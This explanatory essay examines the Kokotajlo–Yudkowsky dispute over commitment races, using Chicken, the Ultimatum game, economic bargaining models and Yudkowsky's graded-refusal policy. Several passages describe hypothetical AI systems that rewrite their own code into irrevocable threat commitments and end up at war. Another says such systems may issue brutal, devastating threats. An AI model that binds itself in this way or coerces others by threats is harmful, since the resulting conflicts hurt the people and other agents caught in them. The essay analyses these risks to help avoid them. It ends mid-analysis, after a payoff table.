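# Who Gets into Commitment Races: Consequentialist Agents in General, or Only Foolish Ones?

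## What a commitment race is and what the two sides disagree about

A commitment race occurs when each party to a conflict gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. Both have reason to commit early, while they still know little about each other, so they risk committing to incompatible demands. The idea belongs to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and to decision theory, which studies how an agent ought to choose.

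Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, described the problem under this name in August 2019 and argued that "consequentialist" agents are prone to it. He wrote that people had been thinking about versions of it since 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also works on decision theory, later replied that only agents who act foolishly when facing an opponent who seems committed end up racing. The two positions overlap a good deal, though they appear to contradict each other. Explaining where they overlap requires two games and a few definitions.

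### Two games

In the Ultimatum game, two players have one round to divide $10, with no haggling. The demander names the share it wants. The responder either accepts and keeps the rest, or refuses, in which case both get nothing. If the demander asks for $6, the responder chooses between $4 and $0.

Chicken has two drivers heading straight at each other, each of whom can swerve or keep going. The payoffs are as follows, with the row driver's number first:

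| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

A crash is far worse than any other outcome, and swerving alone is only a little embarrassing. The drivers can also toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, an option not shown in the table. Each then gets 5 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages to 2.

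An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, taking what the other agent does as fixed. A driver's best response is to swerve if the other driver is going straight, because −1 is better than −100, and to go straight if the other is swerving, because 5 is better than 0. In the Ultimatum game, the best response to any demand below $10 is to accept, because the responder gets some money by accepting and none by rejecting.

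A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two obvious ones, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, each driver independently goes straight with probability 5/104, or just under 5%, which leaves both slightly worse off than if both had swerved. The Ultimatum game has many equilibria. If the responder accepts demands up to $9 but no higher, and the demander asks for $9, neither can do better by changing alone. The same is true if the responder's limit is $5 and the demander asks for $5. So requiring equilibrium does little to settle who gets what.

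Efficiency doesn't single out one outcome either. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. The crash in Chicken is not Pareto-optimal, and neither is the outcome in which both swerve, since the coin would give each driver 2 instead of 0. But every split of the full $10 is, including $9 for one party and $1 for the other. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, takes Chicken and the Ultimatum game as the typical bargaining problems because the parties may insist on different Pareto-optimal outcomes. In a collective action problem, by contrast, everybody agrees on which outcome would be better and only lacks a way to reach it together.

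### Throwing away the steering wheel

A commitment is a binding restriction that an agent places on its own later choices. It is credible when others believe the agent will carry it out. The usual example is a driver in a game of Chicken who pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the other driver is watching.

A promise to go straight would achieve little, because the other driver knows that the first would still rather swerve than crash. Once the first driver's steering wheel is lying in the road, the second driver knows that the first car will certainly go straight, so the best response is to swerve and get −1. The first driver gets 5 by giving up an option, which could never help in a game against nature.

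Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it. If the second driver doesn't notice, their choice is unchanged, and the first driver can no longer swerve to avoid a crash. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve, and both get −100.

In the Ultimatum game, the demander can commit to asking for $9 of the $10 whatever happens, and the responder can commit to refusing any demand above $5. A player who learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose must either give way or get nothing. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, the responder refuses the $9 demand and neither gets any money.

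Two standard theories of rational choice give the same advice to a player who learns of such a commitment in time. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, meaning the one the agent would be happiest to learn it was going to perform. The two can disagree when one agent's choice is evidence about another's. Under EDT, a driver facing an exact copy of itself might treat its own going straight as a sign that the copy will go straight too, whereas CDT treats the copy's choice as something the driver cannot affect. But once the second driver sees the wheel in the road, it already knows that the first cannot swerve, so its own choice provides no further evidence about what the first will do. Swerving has better effects than crashing and is also better news, so both theories recommend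 it.

### Kokotajlo's thesis

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the essay that named the problem, claims that consequentialists can get into races in which they want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon sometimes has disastrous results. It adds that building AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities or better) that can modify itself may be one of the occasions for such a disaster. Kokotajlo described these claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, although a note from September 2020 ranks the problem among the most important things to think about.

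Much depends on the definition of "consequentialist", which Kokotajlo deliberately kept narrow. He meant an agent that chooses only by the expected consequences of the actions open to it. Such an agent does not care how those options came about, for instance whether they resulted from someone's earlier malicious behavior. Kokotajlo wanted to exclude the trivial reading under which everyone is a consequentialist because "obeying the moral law" can always be listed among the consequences of an act. He also admitted that his definition was somewhat fuzzy. An agent that fits it is a narrow consequentialist. A looser use of the word might also cover agents that choose whole policies by their consequences.

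In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes narrow consequentialists as bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and as cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, regardless of the history. A narrow consequentialist that learns of a binding demand for $9 takes the remaining $1, even if the demander bound itself precisely to extract the $9. When two such agents meet, each can gain by making a commitment that the other has to adapt to.

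Reputation reduces this problem somewhat. A child who reasons purely from consequences can still refuse to hand over lunch money if giving in today would invite more bullying tomorrow. Kokotajlo grants that such effects usually dominate in ordinary life, and limits his worry to cases where the stakes are too high or the reputational effects too weak. He also doesn't think repeated play guarantees protection. He cites the folk theorem, the game theory result that, roughly, a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria when players meet repeatedly, including lopsided ones.

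In Kokotajlo's account, who counts as "first" in such a race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, not strictly on clock time. An agent can sometimes work out what another will commit to by reasoning about it, well before the other does anything. On this account, a narrow consequentialist submits, at each point in its own deliberation, to the commitments it has learned of so far. This ordering of whose reasoning depends on whose is called logical time.

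His example of a disaster involves two AI systems, neither of which sets out to exploit anyone. Each thinks briefly about game theory, then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than it would get under the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have hoped for. Both are respectable ideas of fairness, but in many problems they give different divisions. Years later the two systems meet, each judges the other a bully by its own standard, and they go to war.

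Kokotajlo himself raised the obvious objection that no intelligent agent would commit itself so stupidly. He replied that the agent has a reason to wait and learn more, but also a reason to commit before others have finished learning about it, and that the second reason will push it to commit sooner than would otherwise be wise. It may therefore know much less when it commits than it will later.

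### Yudkowsky's reply and Kokotajlo's answer

Yudkowsky made a version of the same objection in a comment under the essay. He had posted it by 30 August 2023, when DiGiovanni published a criticism that refers to it. Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who will in some sense "act like idiots" when somebody presents them with an apparent commitment. In his example, an Ultimatum game where $5 would be fair, he would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demander would expect a little less than $5. *Probabilistic Negotiation* also credits this rule to him. He adds that the demander cannot escape this treatment by committing earlier. An early commitment gains the demander nothing if the responder's policy doesn't depend on when the demand arrives or how firmly the demander has bound itself.

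He supported this with an analogy. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would rather cooperate together than defect together. Yudkowsky recalled that he had invented timeless decision theory, an alternative to CDT and EDT, because he doubted that two perfectly rational minds with common knowledge of each other would have no choice but to defect. He recommended the same suspicion towards the picture of an Ultimatum game in which whoever moves logically first walks away with $9. He found that picture especially odd when it makes the computationally weaker agent the winner. (It can do so because an agent that thinks less may commit sooner, and the more thorough agent then works out what the first has done and gives in.)

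The analogy gives a reason to look for a better policy, but it is weak evidence that one exists. DiGiovanni points out that it applies a lesson from a collective action problem to a bargaining problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who want to escape mutual defection can both see which outcome they would prefer instead, whereas two players who want to avoid losing the $10 have many alternatives and opposing interests over which to choose.

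Kokotajlo replied in the same thread and mostly agreed. He wrote that this was why he had said races happen between *consequentialists*. He had defined the term more narrowly than Yudkowsky did, so the sophisticated reasoning in Yudkowsky's comment counted as nonconsequentialist under his definition. He also agreed that agents worthy of the label "rational" would probably handle these cases gracefully and safely.

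He was not confident that the AI systems people build will be agents of that kind. He argued that experts asked today for an account of rationality would offer CDT, EDT or best-responding to one's opponent, existing theories that are all consequentialist in the narrow sense. Developers might explicitly build such a theory into a system, or a system might pick it up from its surroundings at an early, naive stage. Or narrow consequentialism might work well enough, in single-agent settings and many multi-agent ones, that a system keeps it until it can change itself. By then it would already be thinking about commitment races and caught up in their logic.

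### What remains once the words are sorted out

Part of the dispute is therefore verbal. Suppose a responder learns that the demander has irrevocably bound itself to $6. Kokotajlo calls a responder that is certain to accept, because $4 is more than nothing, a consequentialist, and Yudkowsky calls it an idiot. A responder that sometimes refuses is sane according to Yudkowsky and not a consequentialist under Kokotajlo's definition. They classify agents in much the same way but use different names. Their slogans are compatible even when taken literally, since Kokotajlo says that narrow consequentialists *can* fall into races and Yudkowsky says that *only* foolish agents do. Both can be right if narrow consequentialists are foolish.

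Three questions survive the translation.

Both men talk as if agents that best-respond to commitments really do race, but neither slogan establishes this. An agent that would give in to a commitment it knows about will not necessarily hurry to make one of its own. Whether it does depends on what it expects the other side to do, and on whether the other side will learn of its commitment in time.

**Is there a policy that removes the incentive to commit first?** Yudkowsky described one for a single simple game and said he expected the correct version of the reasoning to generalise. Another participant in the thread, who had been thinking about the problem off and on since 2009, objected that he did not know how to generalise the example and build it into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve, and said he had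 been describing properties a solution would need to have.

The main substantive disagreement is over whether capable agents will share such a policy. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an essay from February 2024, attributes to Yudkowsky roughly the view that superintelligences will surely be clever enough to coordinate on Pareto-optimal outcomes and avoid commitment races. The essay accepts that superintelligences will generally manage things that look impossible to people, but expresses doubt that this rule of thumb settles the question. DiGiovanni argues that greater capability doesn't obviously guarantee a solution, because the difficulty in bargaining comes from other agents, which may also be growing more capable.

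DiGiovanni also thinks that many people dismiss the danger because they confuse two ways of judging a choice: *ex ante*, by what the agent knew when it chose, and *ex post*, by how things turned out. Conflict is wasteful ex post for everyone in it, but the gamble that led to it can still have been reasonable ex ante. Suppose a driver in Chicken is 99% sure that the other will see the missing wheel and swerve. Throwing the wheel away is then worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 on average, nearly twice what the coin toss offers. If both drivers believe this and act on it at the same time, each ends up with −100, even though neither miscalculated. DiGiovanni does expect smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. The two sides disagree about whether being smart is enough to guarantee that they will.

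## How agents that best-respond to commitments come to race

An agent that yields to commitments gives other agents something to gain by making them. If every agent yields to the commitments it observes, each has a reason to commit before the others do. The strength of that reason depends on the payoffs and on what the agents believe about each other.

### Why the responder takes $1

Suppose the demander in the Ultimatum game has irrevocably committed to demanding $9 of the $10, and the responder knows it. A responder that follows CDT accepts the remaining $1, because refusing can't undo the demand and would leave it with nothing.

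An EDT agent also accepts, which may seem surprising given its choice in Newcomb's problem. There, a very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. An EDT agent takes only the closed box ("one-boxes") because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change their contents.

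An EDT responder in the Ultimatum game can't treat refusing as evidence that the demander foresaw a refusal and asked for only $5, because it has already seen that the demand is $9. The game is closer to the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence of what they contain. A predictor that foresees this leaves the million out, just as a demander that foresees acceptance asks for $9.

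A responder that follows EDT could still have reason to refuse if refusing were evidence about something else it cared about. For instance, it might believe that similar agents elsewhere face similar demands and will choose as it does. It has no such reason in a single game with nobody else involved.

An agent that follows standard game theory and best-responds to its opponent accepts too, although Nash equilibrium allows some resistance. In the equilibrium where the demander asks for $5 and the responder plans to refuse anything higher, the responder never has to carry out its plan. If a binding demand for $9 arrives anyway, refusing it costs the responder $1. Many game theorists exclude such plans by requiring subgame perfection, which means that a strategy must be a best response at every point the game could reach, even those the players don't expect to reach. A responder that meets this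 requirement accepts any demand below $10.

### From yielding to demanding

Suppose the demander hasn't yet bound itself to anything. It is sure the responder would accept a demand for $5, and thinks the responder would accept a binding demand for $9 with probability *a*. The binding demand is then worth $9*a* on average, which is more than $5 whenever *a* is above 5/9, so a 60% chance that the responder will yield is enough. If the demander is certain the responder will yield, it can ask for $9.99.

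Kokotajlo's bullies and cowards are the same agents, because the rule that leads them to give in to other agents' commitments also leads them to make their own.

The responder can use the tactic as well. If it visibly commits to refusing any demand above $5 before the demander commits, the demander's best response is to ask for $5. Kokotajlo says the same about threats, which extract concessions unless the victim has first credibly committed not to give in. In a later exchange under the essay, he added that agents have as much incentive to commit early to prevent exploitation as they do to exploit others. An agent that wants no more than its share can therefore join the race too.

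### The commitment stage of Chicken

Chicken is more convenient than the Ultimatum game for working out how often both sides commit, because the two drivers have the same role and either can throw out the steering wheel. Suppose that before the game each driver either waits or commits to going straight, without knowing whether the other has committed. A driver who waits then sees whether the other has committed, and swerves if so. If both wait, they toss the coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.

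| | Other driver commits | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **Wait** | −1, 5 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be one driver's estimate of the probability that the other commits. Committing is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 5 − 105*p*. Waiting is worth 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*. Committing is therefore better only when *p* is below 1/34, or about 3%. A driver who best-responds will wait if they see even a 4% chance that the other has already thrown out the wheel.

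The stage has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver commits and the other waits, so nobody crashes. In the third, each driver commits with probability 1/34, because the other is indifferent between committing and waiting only at that rate. They crash once in 1,156 games on average, and each expects about 1.91, a little less than the 2 they would get if both always waited.

A milder crash changes this a great deal. If each driver loses 2 in a crash instead of 100, committing is better whenever the other driver commits with probability below 3/4. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver commits with probability 3/4, so they crash in 9/16 of games (56%), and each driver's expected payoff is −0.25.

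Committing against a driver who waits gains 3, because it brings 5 instead of 2. Committing against a driver who has also committed loses the difference between crashing and swerving, which is 99 in the original game and 1 in the milder one. The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is 3/102 in the original game and 3/4 in the milder one. So both drivers commit often when crashing is only slightly worse than swerving, and rarely when it is far worse. In the mixed equilibrium, crashes reduce each driver's average payoff by only about 0.09 per game in the original game, compared with 1.13 in the milder one, because fear of the deadlier crash keeps drivers from committing.

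These rates hold only if each driver judges the other correctly. If each thinks the other has a 1% chance of committing, both commit and crash. Best-responding doesn't correct a wrong belief before the crash. So when the stakes are high, the danger comes mainly from agents that underestimate each other's readiness to commit, and an agent that commits early has had little chance to learn how ready the other is.

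So far each driver has had only one moment at which to commit, so there has been no race. Suppose instead that they can commit at any time during the day, and that each soon sees what the other has done. If Ann throws out her wheel at noon, Ben will know by one o'clock that she has committed. Waiting until one would give him another hour to commit without having seen her do it. So if committing is worthwhile for Ann at all, she should do it early, and Ben can reason the same way. Both therefore have reason to commit at the earliest possible moment, when neither has seen anything, and they then face the choice in the table.

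### What economists found

Economists had studied the tactic for decades before Kokotajlo wrote about it. Schelling (1980), in an essay first published in 1956, argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Buying the house for $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying it. Once the seller learns of the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

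Schelling then described a society in which anybody can make an absolutely binding offer by adding the words "cross my heart". If each party knows the worst price the other would accept, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if they have to bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer on signing but reaches the other party only later, both may sign incompatible offers and lose the sale. Schelling noticed that a party that recognises this danger may decide not to commit. His essay has no formal model of how strong this deterrent is.

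*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982) models two bargainers who decide simultaneously whether to attempt a commitment and what share to demand. If their demands are incompatible, each privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down, and both then decide simultaneously whether to do so. In the version that Crawford solved, the penalty is either zero or so large that no bargainer would back down. A bargainer who attempts a commitment is therefore gambling that it will be unable to back down while its opponent still can. According to the summary in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta 2011), equilibria without disagreement typically exist when the large penalty is likely, but every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when that penalty is unlikely enough.

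Dutta's slightly simplified version of the model shows why weaker commitments make disagreement harder to avoid. Each bargainer independently has a probability *q* of finding it prohibitively costly to back down, and otherwise can do so for free. In one equilibrium, each demands a share of (1 + *q*)/2, then backs down if it can do so for free. If *q* is 0.4 and the parties are dividing $10, both demand $7. If both back down, they split the money equally, and if only one does, it gets $3. With probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, neither can back down and both get nothing. Each gets $4.20 on average, compared with $5 from an equal split.

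The parties can't just agree on $5 each. Dutta proves that for any *q* below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some chance of disagreement. If the two had settled on compatible demands, one of them could gain by asking for slightly more, because the opponent would usually be able to back down and both would rarely get stuck. Asking for more is riskier when *q* is higher. The same logic applies in Chicken, where a driver commits only if the chance that the other driver has also committed is small enough.

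Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached starker conclusions. In their model, two negotiators divide a sum of money, and each can either make a binding commitment to a demand at a low cost or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they split the money in a way fixed in advance. If only one commits, the other takes what is left. If both commit to incompatible demands, neither gets any of the money.

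The argument uses iterated strict dominance, which repeatedly deletes strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, sets out the two steps. Suppose there is $10 to divide, flexible negotiators get $5 each, and committing costs 10 cents. Committing to $5 or less is then always worse than staying flexible, which brings at least as much without the fee. Once both sides rule out these commitments, every remaining one demands more than $5, so any two are incompatible.

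Instead of committing to $8, a negotiator can gamble by committing to the whole $10 with probability 80% and otherwise staying flexible. Against a flexible opponent, the $8 commitment brings $7.90 and the gamble $8.92 on average. Against an opponent committed to $9, the $8 commitment loses 10 cents, while the gamble gains 12 cents on average. Against an opponent committed to the whole $10, the $8 commitment loses 10 cents and the gamble loses 8 cents on average. The gamble is better in every case, and a similar gamble beats any other commitment short of $10, so a negotiator that commits at all demands the whole $10.

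This leaves a game of Chicken between demanding everything and staying flexible. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that three outcomes remain if commitments never fail. In two, one party takes all the money, and in the third, conflict is very likely. With the numbers above, each side in the third outcome commits 98% of the time, they clash in 96% of cases, and each gets 10 cents on average. Clashes are so common because a party that gives way to a demand for everything gets nothing, so it loses only the 10-cent fee by clashing instead. Lowering the fee brings the conflict rate closer to 100%.

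The result changes if an attempt at commitment succeeds only with some probability *q* below 1, and a negotiator whose attempt fails becomes flexible again. If the cost of an attempt is low enough, the only outcome that survives is that both negotiators attempt to commit to demanding everything. An attempt is worth the cost even when the opponent is certain to make one too, because the opponent's may fail. Conflict occurs when both attempts succeed, which happens with probability *q*², or 81% of the time if each attempt works nine times in ten.

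In the working paper *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) emphasise that negotiators can fail to agree even when both know how much there is to divide and that the other is rational. This bears directly on Yudkowsky's claim about foolish agents, because nobody in the model miscalculates or lacks information about the stakes. However, "rational" here means that the negotiators avoid dominated strategies, and a negotiator that has stayed flexible takes whatever a committed opponent leaves. Somebody who thinks it foolish to take what is left can accept the mathematics and still deny that wise agents would behave this way.

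Whether bargainers end in disagreement also depends on how commitment is modelled. Dutta questions the assumption that an attempt to commit fails with a fixed probability, whatever the parties have demanded. In his own model, the costs of backing down can take any value in a range, and both parties learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. A greedy demand then makes it harder for the opponent to concede, so the opponent is more likely to stand firm. If the two face the same cost, unknown when they make their demands, disagreement can't happen in equilibrium. When their demands clash, either both stand firm or the bargainer with the much larger demand backs down, so each would prefer to be the more modest one. If the costs are independent, disagreement still can't happen as long as high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution over the range.

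Very weak commitments matter less because they leave the parties with close to what they would have got from ordinary bargaining. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both players' power to commit goes to zero, the outcomes of all equilibria approach a generalised form of the Nash bargaining solution. Some risk of conflict can remain.

With more than two parties, whether commitments can lead to inefficiency depends on the voting rule. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some threshold, and each declaration binds with a fixed probability. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if agreement has to be unanimous, but every equilibrium is efficient under any majority or supermajority rule. This is probably because a majority can leave out a player who demands too much,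 whereas under unanimity every player can block the deal.

### What counts as moving first

In the economic models, the modeller fixes the order in which the players act, whereas Kokotajlo's race takes place in logical time. Suppose Ann is a simple program that demands $9 whoever she faces. Ben, a far more capable program, predicts this and best-responds by accepting $1. Ann comes first in logical time, even if Ben started running years before her, because his choice depends on hers and not vice versa.

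For a narrow consequentialist, therefore, knowing more about an opponent can be a disadvantage. One commenter under the essay expected the agents with more knowledge to win. Kokotajlo answered with a case in which an agent that knows almost nothing commits to war unless its opponent accepts a plan that benefits the agent. If the opponent knows enough to foresee this and is cowardly, it accepts. Schelling had made a similar point about people, that the threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it.

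The agents are thus partly racing to settle on a demand before thinking much about the other side. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so, as Kokotajlo points out, each has to decide how long to think about game theory before it commits. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to claim the larger part of a growing pot or to let it grow. Both do better if the pot grows for a while, but each would like to claim it just before the other does. A player who expects this and reasons backwards from the last turn claims the pot at the first opportunity. Agents in a commitment race who move too early give up the chance to learn more about the world and each other.

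Kokotajlo's two AI systems that go to war over "bullying" are an example of agents that stopped learning too soon. One uses the Nash solution as its standard and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the two can give quite different splits. Suppose Ann and Ben have $10 to divide, but Ben can use at most $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $6.67 and Ben $3.33, because it divides the money in proportion to the most each could have hoped for, which is $10 for Ann and $5 for Ben.

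If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben to the Nash solution, their claims add up to $11.67, more than the $10 available. If they swapped standards, Ann would ask for $5 and Ben for $3.33, leaving $1.67 unclaimed. A disagreement about fairness therefore leads to war only if the claims add up to more than there is, as they do here when each side's standard favours itself.

Each system best-responds when it decides to bind itself, expecting others to adapt. That decision removes its freedom to adapt, so neither system best-responds when the two meet. If either were still free to do so, it would give way rather than fight.

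### Reasons not to hurry

Several people who commented on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that even narrow consequentialists would have to rush. One pointed out that the opponent can refuse to learn of a commitment. In Chicken, for example, a driver can put on a blindfold, and if both drivers do so, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The commenter proposed improving the blindfold by adding a laser scanner whose beep indicates whether the other car has swerved. If both drivers use this equipment, they are back in ordinary Chicken, and neither gains by removing the wheel.

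Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a scanner loses to one who wears only a blindfold, because the driver with the scanner can still react to what the other does. The commenter answered that going without a scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it, so everything again depends on communication. But this answer doesn't refute Kokotajlo's broader point that refusing to look is itself a kind of commitment to act on one's prior beliefs whatever the opponent does. The best equipment depends on what each driver expects the other to choose, and if both guess wrong they can still crash.

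Schelling's essay supports both sides of this exchange. He agreed that someone known to be unavailable for messages has an advantage, because news of the opponent's commitment can't deter them. But he wrote that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender is already committed to the threat, so the person has to become unavailable before the opponent commits. The blindfold protects the driver who puts it on first and makes sure the other knows, so drivers can end up racing to put on blindfolds.

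The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even slight noise in how a second mover observes the first mover's action can eliminate the advantage of moving first. If both players are certain what the first mover will do, the second mover dismisses any surprising observation as an error, so the first mover gains nothing by doing something unexpected. If any action could produce any observation and neither player randomises, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as if both had moved simultaneously.

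In Chicken, noise does not get rid of lopsided outcomes, because "Ann goes straight and Ben swerves" and its reverse are both already equilibria when the drivers move simultaneously. Noise only removes the guarantee that whoever commits first gets the better deal. If both drivers are sure that Ann will swerve, Ben will dismiss a glimpse of her missing steering wheel as a trick of the light and go straight. Ann therefore has good reason not to throw out the wheel, but if she does it anyway, they crash.

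Bagwell's argument also requires the second mover to be certain beforehand of what the first mover will do. Suppose instead that Ben thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that Ann will throw out her wheel, that she will swerve if she still has it, and that he sees correctly 99% of the time. If the wheel looks missing to him, he should raise his estimate that she threw it out to about 9%. He does best to swerve whenever the chance that she will go straight is above 5/104, or just under 5%, so he swerves. Kokotajlo is concerned with agents that are unsure about each other, and such agents can still influence one another through imperfect observations.

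Keeping one's options open is also valuable. Another commenter argued that commitments are a serious disadvantage to an agent because they restrict its future decisions, and that an agent that could enforce them on itself would be far more hesitant to make them than a person who can break an oath. In the commitment stage of Chicken, suppose that waiting adds *v* to a driver's payoff, whatever the other driver does, because he can use what he learns later. Committing is then better only if the other driver commits with probability below (3 − *v*)/102. If *v* is 1, the threshold falls from 1/34 to 1/51, and if *v* is 3 or more, no driver has a reason to commit.

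The objection is therefore correct when flexibility is worth more than the bargaining advantage. But Kokotajlo regards the race as a collective action problem, in which each agent gains by committing sooner than would be best for all of them. The modified game has this structure whenever *v* is between 0 and 3. Both drivers would get 2 + *v* by waiting, but each would rather have the 5 that comes from committing while the other waits. (Conditional commitments, which leave room for exceptions, might reduce the cost of committing early, but an agent still has to decide which exceptions to allow.)

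Reputation can give a best-responder a reason to refuse a demand, but it can also strengthen a demand. Schelling observed that a union negotiating with many employers can stake its bargaining reputation on each wage claim, because visibly backing down in one negotiation would hurt it in all the others. An employer that deals with only one union can't commit itself this way.

Pei's model shows how repeated bargaining could still lead to moderation. Two players divide something in every period, and each division becomes the status quo for the next. If the status quo doesn't depend on what the players do, each either commits to demanding everything or doesn't commit at all, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's analysis. But when past deals set precedents, there are equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs both commit to demanding half in almost every period. Pei proves that such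 equilibria exist, but not that players will reach one.

Kokotajlo expects reputation to restrain AI systems less than it does people. A system that can alter its own code can make more credible and more devastating commitments than a person, and some systems may be harder to retaliate against. AI systems may also not believe that they live among other powerful agents that will bully them for showing weakness. He adds that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially under anarchy.

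A final objection is that power matters more than bargaining skill. One commenter argued that an agent's influence over another is limited by how much harm it can threaten, so strong agents have little need for commitment tactics and weak agents can't achieve much with them. On this view, threats matter mainly between agents of similar strength, or where destroying is much easier than creating.

Unequal strength can settle a game of Chicken. Suppose a truck driver would lose 2 in a crash and the driver of a small car would lose 100. The truck driver commits unless the chance that the other has committed is above 3/4, while the car driver commits only if that chance is below 1/34. If each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has committed, the truck driver commits, the car driver waits, and they don't crash.

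But strength in one respect doesn't always bring bargaining power. Schelling noted that a government too weak to collect taxes may receive assistance that a stronger one would be denied. Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996) describes two opposing effects of inequality on the risk that bargaining breaks down. A weak party is less willing to let talks fail, but the strong party demands more of it, and larger demands are more likely to be refused. Powell considers the net effect unclear. Kokotajlo agreed that power is very useful, and perhaps generally more desirable than a good bargaining position. But he replied that agents able to make commitments may still make them, under the same pressure to do so early, while they understand less.

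## Accepting unfair demands only some of the time

Agents race to commit because they expect others to yield. Yudkowsky proposes that instead of yielding, an agent accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the demander expects to get less than its fair share. This policy is called graded refusal.

Let *F* be the share the responder considers fair for the demander, and *D* the larger share the demander asks for. If a refusal leaves the demander with nothing, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below *F*/*D*. The demander's expected share is then slightly less than *D* × *F*/*D* = *F*.

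In Yudkowsky's example, $5 is fair. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts just under 5/6 of the time, so it expects about $3.33 (5/6 of the remaining $4), and a sixth of the money is lost on average. If the proposer demands $9, the responder accepts just under 5/9 of the time and expects about $0.56, and 44% of the money is lost on average. The last column of the table shows how often people accepted the same demands in an experiment.

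| Demand | Graded refusal accepts (just under) | Responder expects | Average loss | People accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (always) | $5.00 | 0% | 96% |
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | 17% | 79% |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | 29% | 45% |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | 38% | 27% |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | 44% | 20% |

The experimental figures come from *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016), which also gives a formula for the policy, in which the responder accepts a demand of *D* dollars with probability (5/*D*)^1.01. The exponent makes the demander's expected payoff fall slightly as its demand rises, from $5 for a fair demand to about $4.99 for a demand of $6 and $4.97 for a demand of $9. If the responder accepted with probability exactly 5/*D*, the demander would expect $5 from any of these demands and would have no reason to prefer the fair one.

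Graded refusal lets a responder accept as often as possible without making unfair demands profitable, and simpler policies do worse. If the responder accepts everything, the demander can ask for $9.99. Refusing everything above $5 prevents this, but the responder then gets nothing from a demander who honestly believes that $5.01 is fair. A commenter on a later account of the policy proposed accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, so that a responder offered 40% of the money accepts 40% of the time. The demander's best choice is still an even split, but the responder refuses it half the time.

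People refuse large demands much more often than the formula requires. At the acceptance rates in the table, a demander earns $4.74 on average by asking for $6 but only $1.80 by asking for $9. Yudkowsky suggests that refusing this often could make sense if some other responders accept almost anything. He also cites experiments in which responders accepted $2 far more often when the rules prevented the demander from offering more. This suggests that people react partly to the demander's choice, not just to the small amount they receive.

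### Graded refusal in Chicken

In Chicken, a refusal leaves the demander far worse off than getting nothing, so the formula needs a third number, *T*, which is what the demander gets when the responder refuses. The responder should yield with a probability slightly below (*F* − *T*)/(*D* − *T*). A committed driver gets 5 if the other swerves (*D*) and −100 if they crash (*T*), and the coin toss would have given each driver 2 (*F*). The formula gives 102/105, or just over 97%.

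If the responding driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2. The responding driver expects −3.97, compared with −1 from always swerving and −100 from never swerving.

This changes the commitment stage, in which each driver either waits or commits without knowing what the other has done. If both drivers use graded refusal when they have waited and see that the other has committed, the payoffs are as follows:

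| | Other driver commits | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | −100, −100 | 1.85, −3.97 |
| **Wait** | −3.97, 1.85 | 2, 2 |

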